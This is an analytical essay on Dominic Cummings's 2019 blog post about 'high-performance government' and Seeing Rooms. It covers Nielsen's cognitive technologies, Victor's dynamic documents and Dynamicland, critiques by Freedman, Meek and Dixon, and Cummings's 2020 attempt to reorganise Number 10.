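# Dominic Cummings's 2019 post on Seeing Rooms, cognitive technologies and high-performance government

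## The post and its idea of high-performance government

"On the referendum #33" is a long blog post by the British political strategist Dominic Cummings about how governments make decisions and how poor their tools for this are. Social Science Space's *AI May Usurp the Market in Guiding Public Policy Decisions* (2019) dates it to 26 June 2019. In the post, Cummings borrows from two people outside politics. The physicist Michael Nielsen writes about cognitive technologies, which are designed artefacts, such as language, that people internalise and then think with. The interface designer Bret Victor makes documents that contain working models, and in 2014 he proposed a workshop whose tools show makers what the thing they are building is doing. Cummings wanted a version of Victor's workshop for political decisions, which he called a Seeing Room.

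Cummings held no government job when he wrote the post. People knew him as the campaign director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum, and he had earlier advised on school reform in the Department for Education. On 24 July 2019 Boris Johnson became prime minister and took him into Number 10. A UK parliamentary committee chair later introduced him as chief adviser to the Prime Minister from July 2019 to November 2020. Within a month of publication, people were reading his complaint about the machinery of government as a plan.

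Number 10 is the prime minister's office in Downing Street and the staff who work there. The Cabinet Office, next door at 70 Whitehall, coordinates the rest of government. Cummings (2025), in *Heart of Power*, traces its creation to December 1916 and the crisis of the Somme. In an emergency, ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office briefing rooms, and both the rooms and the meetings are called COBR. Cummings thinks the buildings matter, and so does Jack Brown, the first researcher in residence at Number 10. Brown's subject, in *Harold Macmillan and the Geography of Power at No. 10* (2016), was the "two-way relationship" between the house and the people who live and work in it.

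### The argument

James Meek, in the London Review of Books' *The Dreamings of Dominic Cummings*, puts the post at about ten thousand words. The core of it is short, and most of it is in the introduction, which a user of the discussion forum LessWrong copied out in *Link high performance government Dominic Cummings*. Stripped down, it goes like this:

1. In a complex situation, the quality of a decision depends on what the people deciding can see.
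2. Better tools let them see more, and let them catch their mistakes sooner.
3. Governments barely use such tools.
4. So better tools could make governments perform much better.

Cummings uses "see" in a fairly specific sense. He wants tools that let people look inside a system, across time and across possibilities. For example (the example is not his), a minister normally gets one number for a hospital waiting list. With such tools, the minister could find which departments the queue comes from, watch it build up over time, and move some money in a model to see how the queue changes. Cummings also hopes that software can help spot errors, so that people can find a wrong assumption before a policy has failed in public.

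Cummings bases his claim that governments barely use such tools on what he saw himself. Meek reports his description of the Cabinet room, where the only tool left was a broken clock. This is weak evidence about a state that employs thousands of statisticians and economists in other buildings. It better supports a narrower claim, probably the one Cummings cares about, that ministers have little of what those analysts know in front of them, in a form they can question, when they decide.

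The last step is the weakest, because a shortage of tools shows that there is a lot to gain only if that shortage is what makes decisions poor. Ministers might understand a problem perfectly well and still choose badly because they value a good headline more than a good policy.

Cummings also claims that there is "very powerful feedback" between building such tools and improving political decisions. It is easy to see how better tools would improve decisions, since they give ministers reliable knowledge and models they can interact with. For this to be feedback in the strict sense, better decisions would also have to lead to better tools, presumably because a government that had benefited would fund more of them. Cummings says much less about this second link in the introduction, and without it a government would get a single improvement that does not compound.

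He also insists that none of this depends on one's view of Brexit, "about which reasonable people disagree". Logically this is right, since a model of a waiting list is as useful to a Remainer as to a Leaver. His own examples include a fast-moving nuclear crisis and journalists' coverage of politics. But Cummings had a political route in mind. He wrote that anyone setting up a new party in Britain could build in some of these ideas, though it would take very different recruits and perhaps ten years. He added that a crisis that comes once in 50 or 100 years can change things that are normally unchangeable. Four weeks later he went to work in Number 10, without having set up a new party.

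### What counts as high performance

By high-performance government, Cummings means government that works as well as the best technical projects have. He explains the idea mostly through people he admires, which frustrates readers looking for a doctrine. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) found it "hard to work out exactly what Dominic Cummings believes", apart from a consistent enthusiasm for data. He comes closest to defining the idea in a post from a few months earlier, *On the referendum #31*, where he wants Whitehall to stop treating failure as normal and to "align incentives with predictive accuracy, operational excellence and high performance". Including "high performance" makes the definition circular, but the rest of the phrase means that officials should be rewarded for predicting accurately and running things properly.

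Cummings's favourite case is Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. He thinks the physicists at Los Alamos, who dominate the usual story of the atomic bomb, were a fairly small part of the project, and that Groves achieved something harder. Groves quickly built an operation across several secret sites, while many people doubted the bomb was possible, and then made the parts fit together. George Mueller did something similar for the Apollo moon programme. NASA had planned to test its rocket stage by stage, but Mueller had it test everything at once, as close to the lunar configuration as possible. He also cut the management council from fourteen people to four, replaced monthly updates with daily ones, and put all the data on display in a central control room, which helps explain Cummings's attraction to rooms full of screens.

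Meek adds Michael Quinlan, the British defence official and expert on nuclear deterrence, to the list of heroes. Quinlan is a slightly odd fit because he is known for thinking a policy through rather than for building anything, though this also makes his work the closest on the list to what a cabinet does.

Cummings calls Groves and Mueller's approach systems management, a way of delivering very large and technically difficult projects by integrating the work of many separate teams. He believes that governments had this knowledge and lost it. In his account, the Pentagon pushed Groves out as "too difficult", and NASA became an ordinary organisation again once Mueller left after the 1969 landing. If that history is right, high performance is easily lost even where people have achieved it, and a British government would need a way to sustain it after the unusual manager leaves.

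### "People, ideas, machines"

Post #33 opens with a slogan from the American military strategist Colonel John Boyd: "People, ideas, machines — in that order!" The same line heads *On the referendum #31*, where Cummings explains the order. He argues that a new technology is usually available well before a government can use it, because management and operational ideas hold governments back and are "extremely hard to change fast".

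Cummings uses the tank as his historical example. By the end of the First World War, everyone could see that tanks were possible. Britain and France then failed for twenty years to work out how to use them, because the possibilities threatened established interests and never got into official planning. Germany had to rebuild its army from nothing after 1918, which left more room for officers with new ideas, and in 1940 it used the speed of its tanks to shocking effect. Cummings admits that this is a crude summary.

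His modern example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to have AI analyse video from drones. American drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and the analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. The founding team had six members, none of them an expert in AI. They recruited outside specialists, had people label more than 150,000 images by hand, and gave early versions of the software to working analysts, who quickly reported its mistakes. The first algorithms reached analysts supporting real missions just over six months after the project began. An ordinary Pentagon purchase takes years and passes from one organisation to the next, and the software can be obsolete by the time it is delivered.

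Maven is good evidence that a small team with access to its users can deliver quickly. But the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article Cummings quotes measures success mainly by that speed and by praise from military users. Counting cars is also a much narrower job than anything a cabinet faces. Cummings points out that most large commercial projects run late and over budget, and that this record has improved little in decades. He means this as context for Whitehall's failures, but it also suggests that Whitehall's peculiar incentives, which he blames at length, can't be the whole explanation.

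If management limits governments more than technology does, it may seem odd that Cummings followed up with ten thousand words on tools. Another epigraph to post #33, which a Czech blogger reproduced in *Bureaucratic cancer Dominic Cummings* (2019), partly explains why. In it, Robert Taylor, one of the people most responsible for personal computing and the internet, warned that passing on a new way of thinking about information systems is "immensely more difficult than transferring technology". The tools that interest Cummings are supposed to change how people think, so they belong at least as much under "ideas" as under "machines". Installing screens in Downing Street would therefore be the easy part, and by Cummings's own ranking they would achieve little without people who wanted to use them.

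### Rockets and schools

Sam Freedman, who worked with Cummings at the Department for Education, agrees with a good deal of his diagnosis: Whitehall moves its generalists around too often and keeps technical specialists away from decisions. But in *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state*, written just after Cummings left Number 10, Freedman objects that Cummings's favourite examples all come from the American military or from single-party states such as Singapore and China. They are long, technical programmes with little public transparency, and the politician's role in them is to provide the money. None is a major social reform, which Freedman takes as a warning that what Cummings wants may be impossible in a British democracy.

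Taken literally, this is too strong. NASA was a civilian agency, and Cummings also writes admiringly about PARC, Xerox's research laboratory. But neither is an example of social reform, and Cummings supplies some of the best evidence for Freedman's point about transparency. He writes in *On the referendum #31* that lawmakers would be stunned to learn how little legal process the Manhattan Project and Apollo involved. He also cites Mueller's late view that Apollo would now be possible only as a secret programme, which is not an option for a health secretary running the NHS.

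Jennifer Dixon examines that case in *Cummings, Cognitive Bias, and the NHS*. The experts in a laboratory sit near the top, whereas those in the NHS work on the wards and in general practices. Dixon thinks that many small improvements by those staff may together achieve more than a few impressive inventions would. Speeding up these improvements takes patience from managers, honest learning from error and better data. She says Cummings values all of these too, and her main objection is that he looks for progress in the wrong place.

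Freedman's most damaging evidence comes from the department where he and Cummings both worked. No policy that either of them handled there was properly evaluated, for instance by a randomised trial, because ministers rolled the policies out nationally without a pilot. Cummings himself complained about the lack of piloting in government in a 2014 essay that Dixon summarises. The department could have used randomised trials, which are an old tool for seeing. As Freedman tells it, ministers had spent so much money and political capital on academies (state schools outside local-authority control) that they could not consider that academies might not work. He adds that a minister typically lasts about two years in a job, and that only one in ten of the junior ministers appointed in 2010 survived to the end of that Parliament, so they have little use for evidence that arrives in year four. He proposes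 binding ministers first, for instance with a rule that every policy outside an emergency needs a pilot and an independent evaluation.

This point addresses the weak step in post #33's argument, and it seems largely right. Better tools would help a minister who wanted to know the answer, but Freedman gives evidence that ministers often have reasons not to want it.

In *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong*, Freedman (2022) argues that rules and institutional norms matter more than brilliant people, because they stop bad actors from wrecking a system. He accepts that Cummings acted in good faith when he tried to get round procurement rules during the pandemic, but says the rules exist to guard against people acting in bad faith.

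Cummings comes closest to replying to Freedman in an essay on Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, though he addresses Westminster opinion in general rather than Freedman by name. In *People, Ideas, Machines XVI*, Cummings (2026) answers those who call Singapore too small to learn from by pointing to Deng Xiaoping, who applied its lessons to China. He also praises Singapore's health system and its individual savings accounts for health and welfare. These are social reforms, so he now has an answer to that part of the objection. But they were carried out by a state that one party has governed since 1959, so the part about democracy still stands. Cummings responds that a British party could "win a big majority" on an agenda that included some of Lee's big ideas, and that the Conservatives failed to sell anything of the kind because they communicate badly. He may be right, but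 no party has tested this forecast.

### Technocracy and the popular will

Meek describes Brexit as a project of majority will that put faith, hope and anger above expertise. He contrasts this with the government Cummings dreams of, which only a tiny number of very clever people with scientific training would control. Meek concludes that Cummings really objects to the EU's inefficiency and, since much of that comes from deferring to disagreements between member nations, must implicitly find the EU too democratic. Similarly, Social Science Space described an elite of trained administrators and the revival of a faith in scientific policy-making that had died in the 1970s. Martin Stanley (2020), in *Dominic Cummings Should Read the Research*, also thought Cummings was set on a strong centre that could overrule "a weak Cabinet and a compliant Parliament".

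The charge fits the list of heroes, none of whom ever stood for election, but it fits less well with what Cummings has written about the public. In *On the referendum #31* he argues that reducing the gravest risks, including nuclear war, will take an alliance of technical people and political renegades, with the public's role being to "surround" the insiders who resist. In the 2026 essay he says that leaving the EU made MPs responsible again for decisions they had been able to blame on Brussels, which is the kind of democratic argument for Brexit that Meek found missing. He adds that Britain's revival is "not mainly a technocratic project" but a spiritual one, a matter of whose side its leaders are on.

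For Cummings, the public's role is mostly to break open the old system, and Meek is right that a few exceptional people then do the steering. But Cummings suggested in the introduction to post #33 that the tools could improve public debate about politics as well as decisions in Whitehall, and a voter could change the assumptions in one of Victor's documents as easily as a minister could.

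## Tools for thinking: Nielsen's cognitive technologies and Victor's dynamic documents

A cognitive technology is an artefact that people internalise and use to think. Nielsen's main example is language. A child hears an unfamiliar word, tries it out later, and gradually uses it in more complicated ways until it becomes part of how she thinks.

His visual examples include Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground. The official map was becoming too complicated to read, so Beck gave up geographic accuracy to show more clearly how stations connect. People who know the map well can plan a journey in its terms (two stops north, then change) without looking at it. But because the map doesn't show true distances, they may also take a train between two stations a few minutes' walk apart.

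Most useful tools don't change their users like this. Dynamicland, Victor's research lab, gives the example of an abacus and a calculator. Someone who learns arithmetic on an abacus can still do it when the abacus is gone, whereas a calculator provides an answer without insight. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) uses "cognitive outsourcing" for handing a problem to a machine and "cognitive transformation" for a tool changing what people think with. By this standard, a minister who reads a forecast off a screen has outsourced the forecasting, and she has gained a cognitive technology only if she asks better questions in the next meeting without the screen.

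To build such tools, Nielsen suggests putting a subject's deep principles, and the private mental pictures that experts use, into the interface, so that learning the program means learning the subject. His own prototypes are for physics, and one represents the conservation of energy as a surface on the screen. He contrasts Photoshop, whose users learn a lot about images, with Microsoft Word, which people can master without learning to write, because there are few precise ideas about how to write well. Government is mostly closer to writing than to physics, but Cummings's hopes are most plausible for problems that can be modelled fairly well with mathematics, such as queues and epidemics.

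### Memory as a choice

Cummings also takes a more modest tool from Nielsen, one that would "make memory a choice". In *Augmenting Long-term Memory*, Nielsen (2018) describes how he uses Anki, a program that schedules flashcard reviews. Each time he answers a card correctly, the interval before its next review grows, from one day to two days, six days, a fortnight and so on. If he gets it wrong, the schedule starts again. This method, called spaced repetition, works because each successful recall strengthens the memory, so the next review can come later.

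Nielsen takes about 8 seconds to review a card. Reviewing it every week for 20 years would take 20 × 52 × 8 seconds, or a little over two hours. With expanding gaps between reviews, he estimates a total of 4 to 7 minutes, including the occasional failure. He therefore memorises any fact that seems worth ten minutes of his future time, as well as any that strikes him, since people often can't tell in advance what will matter. He calls memory a choice because he can decide to keep a fact, knowing it will take only a few minutes of review, while most people find out later whether they remember it.

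He acknowledges that this is one enthusiast's experience. Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) provide some evidence from other people. They built Quantum Country, an online introduction to quantum computing. Its first essay has 112 questions in the text, which readers then review at increasing intervals. In a small experiment on eight of the questions, 16 readers who reviewed as usual went from 89% correct to 96% in two weeks. Another 25 readers, whose reviews were delayed by two weeks, went from 91% to 87%. That fall could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the groups at the end is larger than the margins of error.

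Matuschak and Nielsen also found that after six rounds of review, readers had typically remembered each answer across a gap of about 54 days. The reviews took about 95 minutes in total, on top of about four hours of reading. The 54-day figure partly depends on the review schedule, since readers can't show that they remember an answer for that long until the program leaves a gap of that length between reviews.

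The benefit to ministers is probably small. Nielsen's calculation covers 20 years, but Freedman's typical minister stays in a job for about two. Over two years, even reviewing a flashcard every week would take only 14 minutes per fact. An official who stayed with one subject would gain much more, but Whitehall rarely lets officials do so. Cummings was thinking of schools. In the introduction copied in *Link high performance government Dominic Cummings*, he complains that people who work on education policy hardly ever think about "how to improve learning". The case for schools is stronger because pupils have to remember things for years.

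### Documents with a model inside

Victor's dynamic documents are closer to what a cabinet needs, because they let people see what a decision might do. *What can a technologist do about climate change?* (2015) starts with an American debate about old cars. The economist Alan Blinder proposed in 2008 that the government pay people to scrap their most polluting vehicles, and a $3 billion federal programme followed in 2009. Supporters said it would cut emissions and save drivers money, while critics said it would cost at least ten times as much as other ways of cutting carbon. Hardly anyone showed readers a calculation, so they had to decide whom to believe.

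Victor rewrote the proposal as a few sentences with adjustable numbers. Readers can drag the budget or the size of the rebate and immediately see the estimates of petrol and carbon saved change. They can also open an estimate to see how Victor calculated it. A spreadsheet can hold the same model, but as Victor puts it in a passage Nielsen copied into his *Working notes on cognitive tools*, "a spreadsheet is not an explanation". A spreadsheet has no author to guide the reader through what the results mean.

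Suppose a city is thinking of charging people to drive into its centre, and officials send the mayor a dynamic document (the numbers here are invented). It begins with 100,000 cars a day and a charge of £5. The officials assume that each pound of the charge makes 4% of the original drivers give up the trip. So 80,000 cars still come, and the city collects £400,000 a day. The mayor can drag both the £5 and the 4%, and the model behind them is two lines long:

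cars = 100,000 × (1 − response × charge)

revenue = charge × cars

| Charge | Cars a day, 4% response | Revenue a day, 4% response | Cars a day, 8% response | Revenue a day, 8% response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 80,000 | £400,000 | 60,000 | £300,000 |
| £10 | 60,000 | £600,000 | 20,000 | £200,000 |
| £15 | 40,000 | £600,000 | −20,000 | −£300,000 |

If the response is 4%, doubling the charge to £10 brings in another £200,000 a day. Raising it further to £15 adds no revenue but removes another 20,000 cars, so it makes sense only if the mayor wants less traffic for its own sake. If the response is 8%, doubling the charge cuts revenue by £100,000 a day. People who were arguing about whether £10 is too much can now argue about how drivers respond, which a trial could help settle.

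### What the reader cannot change

The bottom right of the table shows minus 20,000 cars paying minus £300,000, because the officials assumed that the response is a straight line. Anyone would catch that mistake, but most are harder to see. At £5, the model removes 20,000 cars, but perhaps 5,000 of them now drive round the edge of the zone, through residential streets. The mayor could drag the two numbers all afternoon without finding this out, because nobody put those streets in the model, and the £400,000 would look just as precise as before. Playing with the document might even make things worse, if the mayor mistakes exploring the model for exploring the city.

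Nielsen noticed the problem and asked in his working notes on Victor's documents, "What happens when we step outside the model?" He wrote only the first two words of an answer.

Victor's answer is that readers should inspect the formulas and, if they disagree, adapt the model into a competing one based on their own assumptions and argue from that. People on the residential streets could publish a version that includes their streets. He also expects that readers will have to learn to "read" a model and recognise its limitations.

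Victor's essay describes a real case that is a good test of this answer, though he tells it for a different reason. In 1975 California's energy commission drafted a building standard that would have limited windows to 15% of wall area, whichever way they faced. Its staff had simulated houses with a program set to hold the indoor temperature at 72°F all year, and on that assumption windows wasted energy. The program could also let the temperature float, but bugs kept that option from working properly. The physicist Art Rosenfeld noticed that the draft didn't seem to mention the sun. He contacted the commission, found out about the setting, and decided that California needed better programs. Software he developed was soon widely used to set building standards.

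A competing model can replace a bad one, as Victor hopes, but it took a physicist who already suspected the answer was wrong. An official dragging a slider for window area would have wrongly concluded that less glass is better. Ministers would need people like Rosenfeld to examine their models, and would have to let them publish rival versions.

There are practical obstacles too. Victor abandoned an earlier set of dynamic documents about saving energy after three analyses because finding the data was so painful. When he worked on Al Gore's book about climate change, the editors immediately rejected his interactive graphics. They required every number to have appeared in a scientific paper, and a model produces numbers that nobody has published. Government lawyers might well react the same way.

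Victor also wanted better tools for people who build models. He proposed a public library of scientific models that authors could drop into a document, much as programmers download each other's code. For engineers, he wanted software that shows every variable in a system at once and lets them change the system while they watch. He thought enthusiasm for "big data" was misplaced because decisions are about the future, while data describes the past.

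### Dynamicland and Realtalk

Victor had largely moved on from his dynamic documents by the time Cummings recommended them. In *Climate Change*, a note on the 2015 essay, he recalls that the essay prompted "a kind of crisis" that eventually led to Dynamicland. The lab grew out of a research group that the computing pioneer Alan Kay set up in the spirit of Xerox PARC. According to *At Dynamicland, The Building Is The Computer*, the software company SAP paid for the group, and Kay hired Victor as one of its three principal investigators.

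Dynamicland's researchers invented Realtalk, a computing environment with its own operating system and programming languages. According to Dynamicland's FAQ, people using it work side by side and build computational models by hand from physical materials. Cameras recognise the objects, and projectors display the results on and around them. In *Dynamicland intro*, Victor (2024) describes this as putting programs onto ordinary objects, so that people can explore ideas together without "scrolling around in screens". The road-charge model might become a street map on a table. One official would move a marker to change the charge while another put down a card for the residential streets, and everyone present would see who had changed what.

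In December 2018, six months before Cummings's post, Victor (2018) replied to a foundation's request by calling most work on digital tools for an informed society "mostly palliative". He thought building more apps would only make things worse. A government that put dynamic documents on its ministers' tablets would therefore be following Victor's ideas from 2015. It couldn't simply buy Realtalk, the later version, because Realtalk is a research lab's prototype of a new medium.

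### The argument over AI

Nielsen and Victor want similar things from computers, but they disagreed sharply about whether AI could provide them. Nielsen and the designer Shan Carter made the case for AI with a tool for altering fonts. It used a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts. The network can describe a letter with 40 numbers, while an image of the letter needs 4,096 pixels. To make a control for boldness, they averaged the 40 numbers over some bold fonts and subtracted the average for some ordinary ones. Adding a little of the difference to any font's numbers makes the font bolder.

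The tool does more than thicken lines. It also lowers the bar of a capital A, for example, which keeps the hole above it open and the letter legible. Professional designers do this too, but nobody had programmed the rule. Carter and Nielsen think people can learn controls like this well enough to think with them, as skilled Photoshop users think in layers. They admit that the tool is crude and often drops the tail of the Q. They also warn that such networks pick up prejudices. In some models of faces, adding a smile made a person look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures.

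Nielsen and Carter sent Victor a draft, and he replied on 18 November 2017, "I'm opposed." In the email, now online as *Is this the civilization we really want?*, Victor (2017) asks whether the tool's user learns the principle about the letter A or only gets the bold font. He thinks a tool that augments intelligence must improve people's understanding of their subject. He borrows Kay's comparison of a bicycle, which amplifies the body's own effort, with a car, which lets the muscles wither.

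Victor also doubted that a network could learn what fonts mean from their shapes. When he used the typeface Optima at Apple, his boss told him to stop because Apple was not an Italian restaurant or the Munich Olympics. He thought invention means leaving the range of what already seems natural, whereas Carter and Nielsen's tools were designed to keep people within it.

Carter and Nielsen published sixteen days later and thanked Victor. They accept that the principle about the A is "merely implicit in the model", and that a better tool would make it explicit. On invention, they reply that much of a designer's work is competent recombination of existing practice, and that a sufficiently powerful model might contain ideas that humans haven't had. Victor had already objected to the claim about recombination in the draft, saying that creative work doesn't feel like that to the people doing it.

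Victor is right about the font tool, even by Nielsen's definition, because someone could drag the boldness control for years without noticing what happens to the A. (His complaint that it made ugly fonts is weaker now that generative models are so much better.) The mayor could use the road-charge document just as thoughtlessly, dragging the charge until the revenue looked good. The important difference is that she could also read the document's two lines of arithmetic and object to them, whereas the font network has nothing comparable to read.

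Dynamicland still lists the 2017 email, under *Realtalk replies*, as its perspective on AI. It has since added an objection to AI agents, which Jim Nielsen (2025), a different Nielsen, quotes in his blog post *Dynamicland FAQ*. The lab thinks that relying on an artificial assistant takes away chances to deepen relationships with real people, and it dislikes "the mindset that accompanies owning servants".

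### Language models as authors

In 2015 Victor complained that tools for writing dynamic documents hardly existed. For small models, this obstacle has largely gone. Someone can describe the road charge to a language model in a paragraph of plain English and get back a working page with two sliders, since the program needs only a little arithmetic and some standard controls. Victor's competing models also become much cheaper, because residents who want their streets included no longer need to hire a programmer.

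It does not show how drivers will respond. The program needs a figure for that response, so if the mayor's staff forget to specify one, the language model may fill in 4%. The staff can find the number if they look, but they have less reason to look for an assumption that none of them made.

The rival models may also be similar. *AI as Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025) cites research in which knowledge workers using AI collectively produced a smaller range of ideas than people working without it. If the city and its critics ask the same language model for a traffic model, both could leave out the same streets.

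People may also not have understood the result, even if they think they have. AI Engineer, a conference for people who build software with AI, has an account of a talk in which the programmer Geoffrey Litt describes sending a colleague a proposed code change that he believed he had read and understood. She asked him a basic question about it, and he couldn't answer. The suggested remedy is to test one's understanding before asking for a review, and the account cites Matuschak and Nielsen's questions in Quantum Country as a model. For the road-charge document, a good question would be where the missing 20,000 cars went.

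## Seeing Rooms: the design, the objections and the attempt to build one

Victor's dynamic documents let readers question an argument. For people building physical things, he proposed a whole room in his May 2014 talk "Seeing Spaces". Hobbyists and engineers already had maker spaces, shared workshops with equipment such as 3D printers that few people can afford alone. Victor thought these workshops helped people build things but did little to help them understand how those things behaved. Once a project contains sensors and software, nobody can tell what it is doing by looking at it from outside.

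Suppose a maker builds a small robot to follow a black line on the floor, but it keeps leaving the line at one corner. To see inside the robot, she displays its sensor readings on the wall while it drives, and finds that the sensor doesn't detect the line at that corner. To see across time, she scrolls back through the last twenty laps and notices that the readings get weaker as the battery drains. To see across possibilities, she runs the robot at ten sensitivity settings and compares the tracks side by side. She might have found a good setting by trial and error, but seeing the robot in these three ways also shows her why it works.

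Victor wanted a room because craftspeople have usually worked in rooms, surrounded by their tools, while people who use software do everything in a small rectangle on a desk. On a wall, all ten tracks can stay in view, and a colleague can walk up and point at one. Victor and Hellman (2014) describe the talk *Seeing Spaces* as only "nominally" about maker spaces, and really about using room-sized media to see across time and possibilities in the physical world. Victor's audiences tended to miss this kind of broader purpose. *Dynamicland, seeing spaces, and design studio*, a designer's blog post (tinkererthinker, 2017), quotes his complaint about the response to an earlier talk: "Everyone thought I was interested in programming environments."

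### From makers to ministers

The introduction copied in *High performance government* describes Cummings's version as a room "designed to support decisions in complex environments". In a fuel shortage like Britain's in autumn 2021, ministers would want to see inside the shortage (whether the depots lack fuel or the hauliers lack drivers), across time (how quickly each region's fuel ran down) and across possibilities (what happens if soldiers drive tankers to Kent first).

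The third kind of seeing changes most in the move from makers to ministers. The maker's robot actually drove its ten tracks, but ministers can't run a fuel shortage ten times. Their alternatives exist only in a model, which can leave out something important, as the road-charge document left out the residential streets. People also react to the government, whereas the robot behaves the same whoever is watching. If a minister announces that Kent is running low on fuel, drivers there may rush to fill up.

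Cummings makes much of his case with photographs. Meek, in the London Review of Books, describes them contrasting the Cabinet room, with its chandeliers and long green baize table, with NASA's Mission Control and the control centres of power grids and the Large Hadron Collider. In those control rooms, people sit together in front of banks of screens that show everyone all the data. Cummings also compares government offices with a carpenter's workshop, as Gus Carter noted in the *Spectator*. The workshop is closer to what Victor had in mind.

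For the Cabinet room, Cummings picks the summer of 1914, when Europe went to war, and October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks the room has got worse since the nineteenth century. Lord Salisbury used the fireplace as a tool, walking round the table at the end of a meeting to gather up the sensitive papers and then burning them. The fireplace is now blocked, and the only other tool in the room, the clock, is broken.

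This is funny, but it doesn't show that better equipment would have led ministers to decide differently. The biggest gap in the British cabinet's knowledge in July 1914 was what other governments intended to do, and a wall of screens could not have filled it. *Evolution of design patterns in joint decision-making spaces* (2024), a design paper, reports that little is known about how the design of decision-making rooms affects the people using them. So it is hard to say how much of Mission Control's success came from the room and how much from its staff's training.

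A Seeing Room is also easy to confuse with a dashboard or a command centre. In the fuel shortage, a dashboard would show the share of filling stations in each region that had run dry, and staff in a command centre would order tankers to Kent. In a Seeing Room, ministers would examine the reasons for the Kent figure and compare sending tankers there with sending them to Leeds before anyone gave the order.

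Much of the coverage treated these as the same thing. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism called Seeing Rooms "control centres", and Stanley quoted an August 2020 press report of a "NASA-style mission control centre" that would impose the government's will on officials. Cummings invited the confusion, because people use the rooms in his photographs both to run things and to understand them, and he did want Number 10 to have more control over Whitehall.

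### What controllers have and ministers lack

Flight controllers share the goal of bringing the spacecraft home, whereas ministers often disagree about goals, and sometimes a single minister's goals change from day to day. *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (Cummings, 2023) reproduces messages from August 2020 in which Simon Case, who became Cabinet Secretary the following month, complained that Johnson "changes strategic direction every day". That week Johnson was moving between fear of a second wave and letting the virus spread. A Seeing Room could have shown him the likely results of each policy, but he would still have had to choose one and stick to it.

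Controllers also have a good model of what they control. The collider's operators know the physics of their magnets very well. Cummings says the Treasury never modelled the economy under different scenarios while he was in Number 10, and that the only such work he saw came from outside academics. He could reasonably reply that this is a reason to build models. Meek's objection in the London Review of Books is harder to answer. He thinks Victor and the military managers Cummings admires worked on problems that suit data, whereas health and education are "great soupy swirls of problems and solutions". If a school's exam results go up, a minister with every number on the wall may still not know whether the teaching improved or the school started entering weaker pupils for easier subjects.

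Cranfield University's blog post *Visual Control, UK Government and Large Hadron Collider!* (August 2019) uses the same contrast to argue for the screens. It relies on Cynefin, a scheme for sorting problems, which separates complicated systems, where experts can work out in advance what will cause what, from complex ones, where people can usually explain an outcome only afterwards. The post calls the collider complicated and the British government complex, and concludes that ministers need shared screens and simulations even more than the physicists do. Ministers could ask, for instance, what a vote for Brexit would do to the economy.

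By Cynefin's own logic, a simulation is likely to answer that sort of question badly. The argument works better for information about the present, since ministers who have to decide something together should at least start from the same figures. (The post also points out that a photograph of the Cabinet room shows two clocks telling different times.)

A minister who spots a problem on a screen may also be unable to do much about it, whereas an operator in a power-grid control room can switch a line off. For example, in September 2020 the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, ordered his own department's head of human resources to stop slowing down recruitment for the Covid testing team. By Cummings's account, the official at first ignored him, and they had to hold the meeting again and repeat the demand.

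Many people who study government think that carrying out a decision is harder than making it, and one of Cummings's own stories is a good test of this. At a meeting in the Cabinet room on 26 March 2020, officials said that protective equipment for NHS staff would arrive in the summer, after the peak of the epidemic. When someone asked why, it turned out that the equipment was coming from China by sea, because that was how the government bought it. A screen comparing delivery dates with the forecast peak would probably have exposed the problem sooner than that simple question did, but somebody would still have needed the authority to break the usual rules and book planes.

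Cummings's evidence also suggests a difference that his photographs don't show. The collider's operators can all look at the same data because none of them gains by leaking it. Cummings says that ministers leaked so much that officials avoided serious discussion in any large group. In cabinet committees, ministers read out bullet points that officials had written for them, and officials largely drafted the conclusions before the meeting. Better screens would achieve very little in such a committee unless its members first started using the meeting to find something out.

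The Conversation's *Time to ditch Dominic Cummings' technocratic, mechanical vision of government* goes further and attributes to Cummings the view that every social challenge has an algorithm. This is unfair, because he told the inquiry that more process would not have saved the day in 2020, and that any process works only with better leadership, people and training. Boyd's slogan follows the same order, with machines last.

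### Chile's operations room

The analogy with a control room should work best in an emergency, when most people want the same thing and the problem is largely physical. Chile built a similar room in the early 1970s. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over much of the country's industry and hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run it. Under Project Cybersyn, factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where software looked for unusual changes. Beer's team also worked on a simulator of the economy and built an operations room with seven swivel chairs, which had buttons in the armrests for changing the displays. Much of the material on the screens was slides that designers had drawn by hand.

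In October 1972 truck owners went on strike and threatened to cut off supplies. The government used the telex network to find out where goods were short and to direct the trucks that were still running. The operations room remained a prototype, and the project ended with the military coup of September 1973.

Cybersyn is therefore a poor test of the room, since no government ever ran an economy from it. The project is better evidence for the telex network behind the room. During the strike, officials needed fast reports from people on the spot and someone who could send a truck. The telex machines helped with both, and officials could have used them from an ordinary office.

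### The move to 70 Whitehall

Cummings started pushing to reorganise Number 10 in January 2020, mostly for reasons other than Covid. In his statement he says that Johnson agreed and then dropped the idea later that month, complaining that Cummings wanted to push him into another room "like an old labrador". Cummings tried again in May. On 29 July, after walking round the building with Johnson, he emailed colleagues that the prime minister had signed off a detailed plan. Johnson would take over the Cabinet Secretary's office, the secure area would extend further into 70 Whitehall, and a single team would handle both policy and delivery to catch problems earlier.

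Cummings then had an operation and was stuck at home. He says that while he was away, Johnson listened to people who visited him, objected to moving his own office, and told others that the plan was a plot to demote him. The move stopped halfway, with half the team in Number 10 and half in 70 Whitehall.

Reports from the time fit this. Brown's *How will Dominic Cummings' Nasa-style Whitehall command centre work?* described that week's "exodus" of advisers and officials to 70 Whitehall, and TheArticle's *Are Gove and Cummings running Britain or blowing it up?* mentioned a "Star Trek mission control room" there. But the explanation for the halt comes from Cummings, who had fallen out badly with Johnson by the time he gave it.

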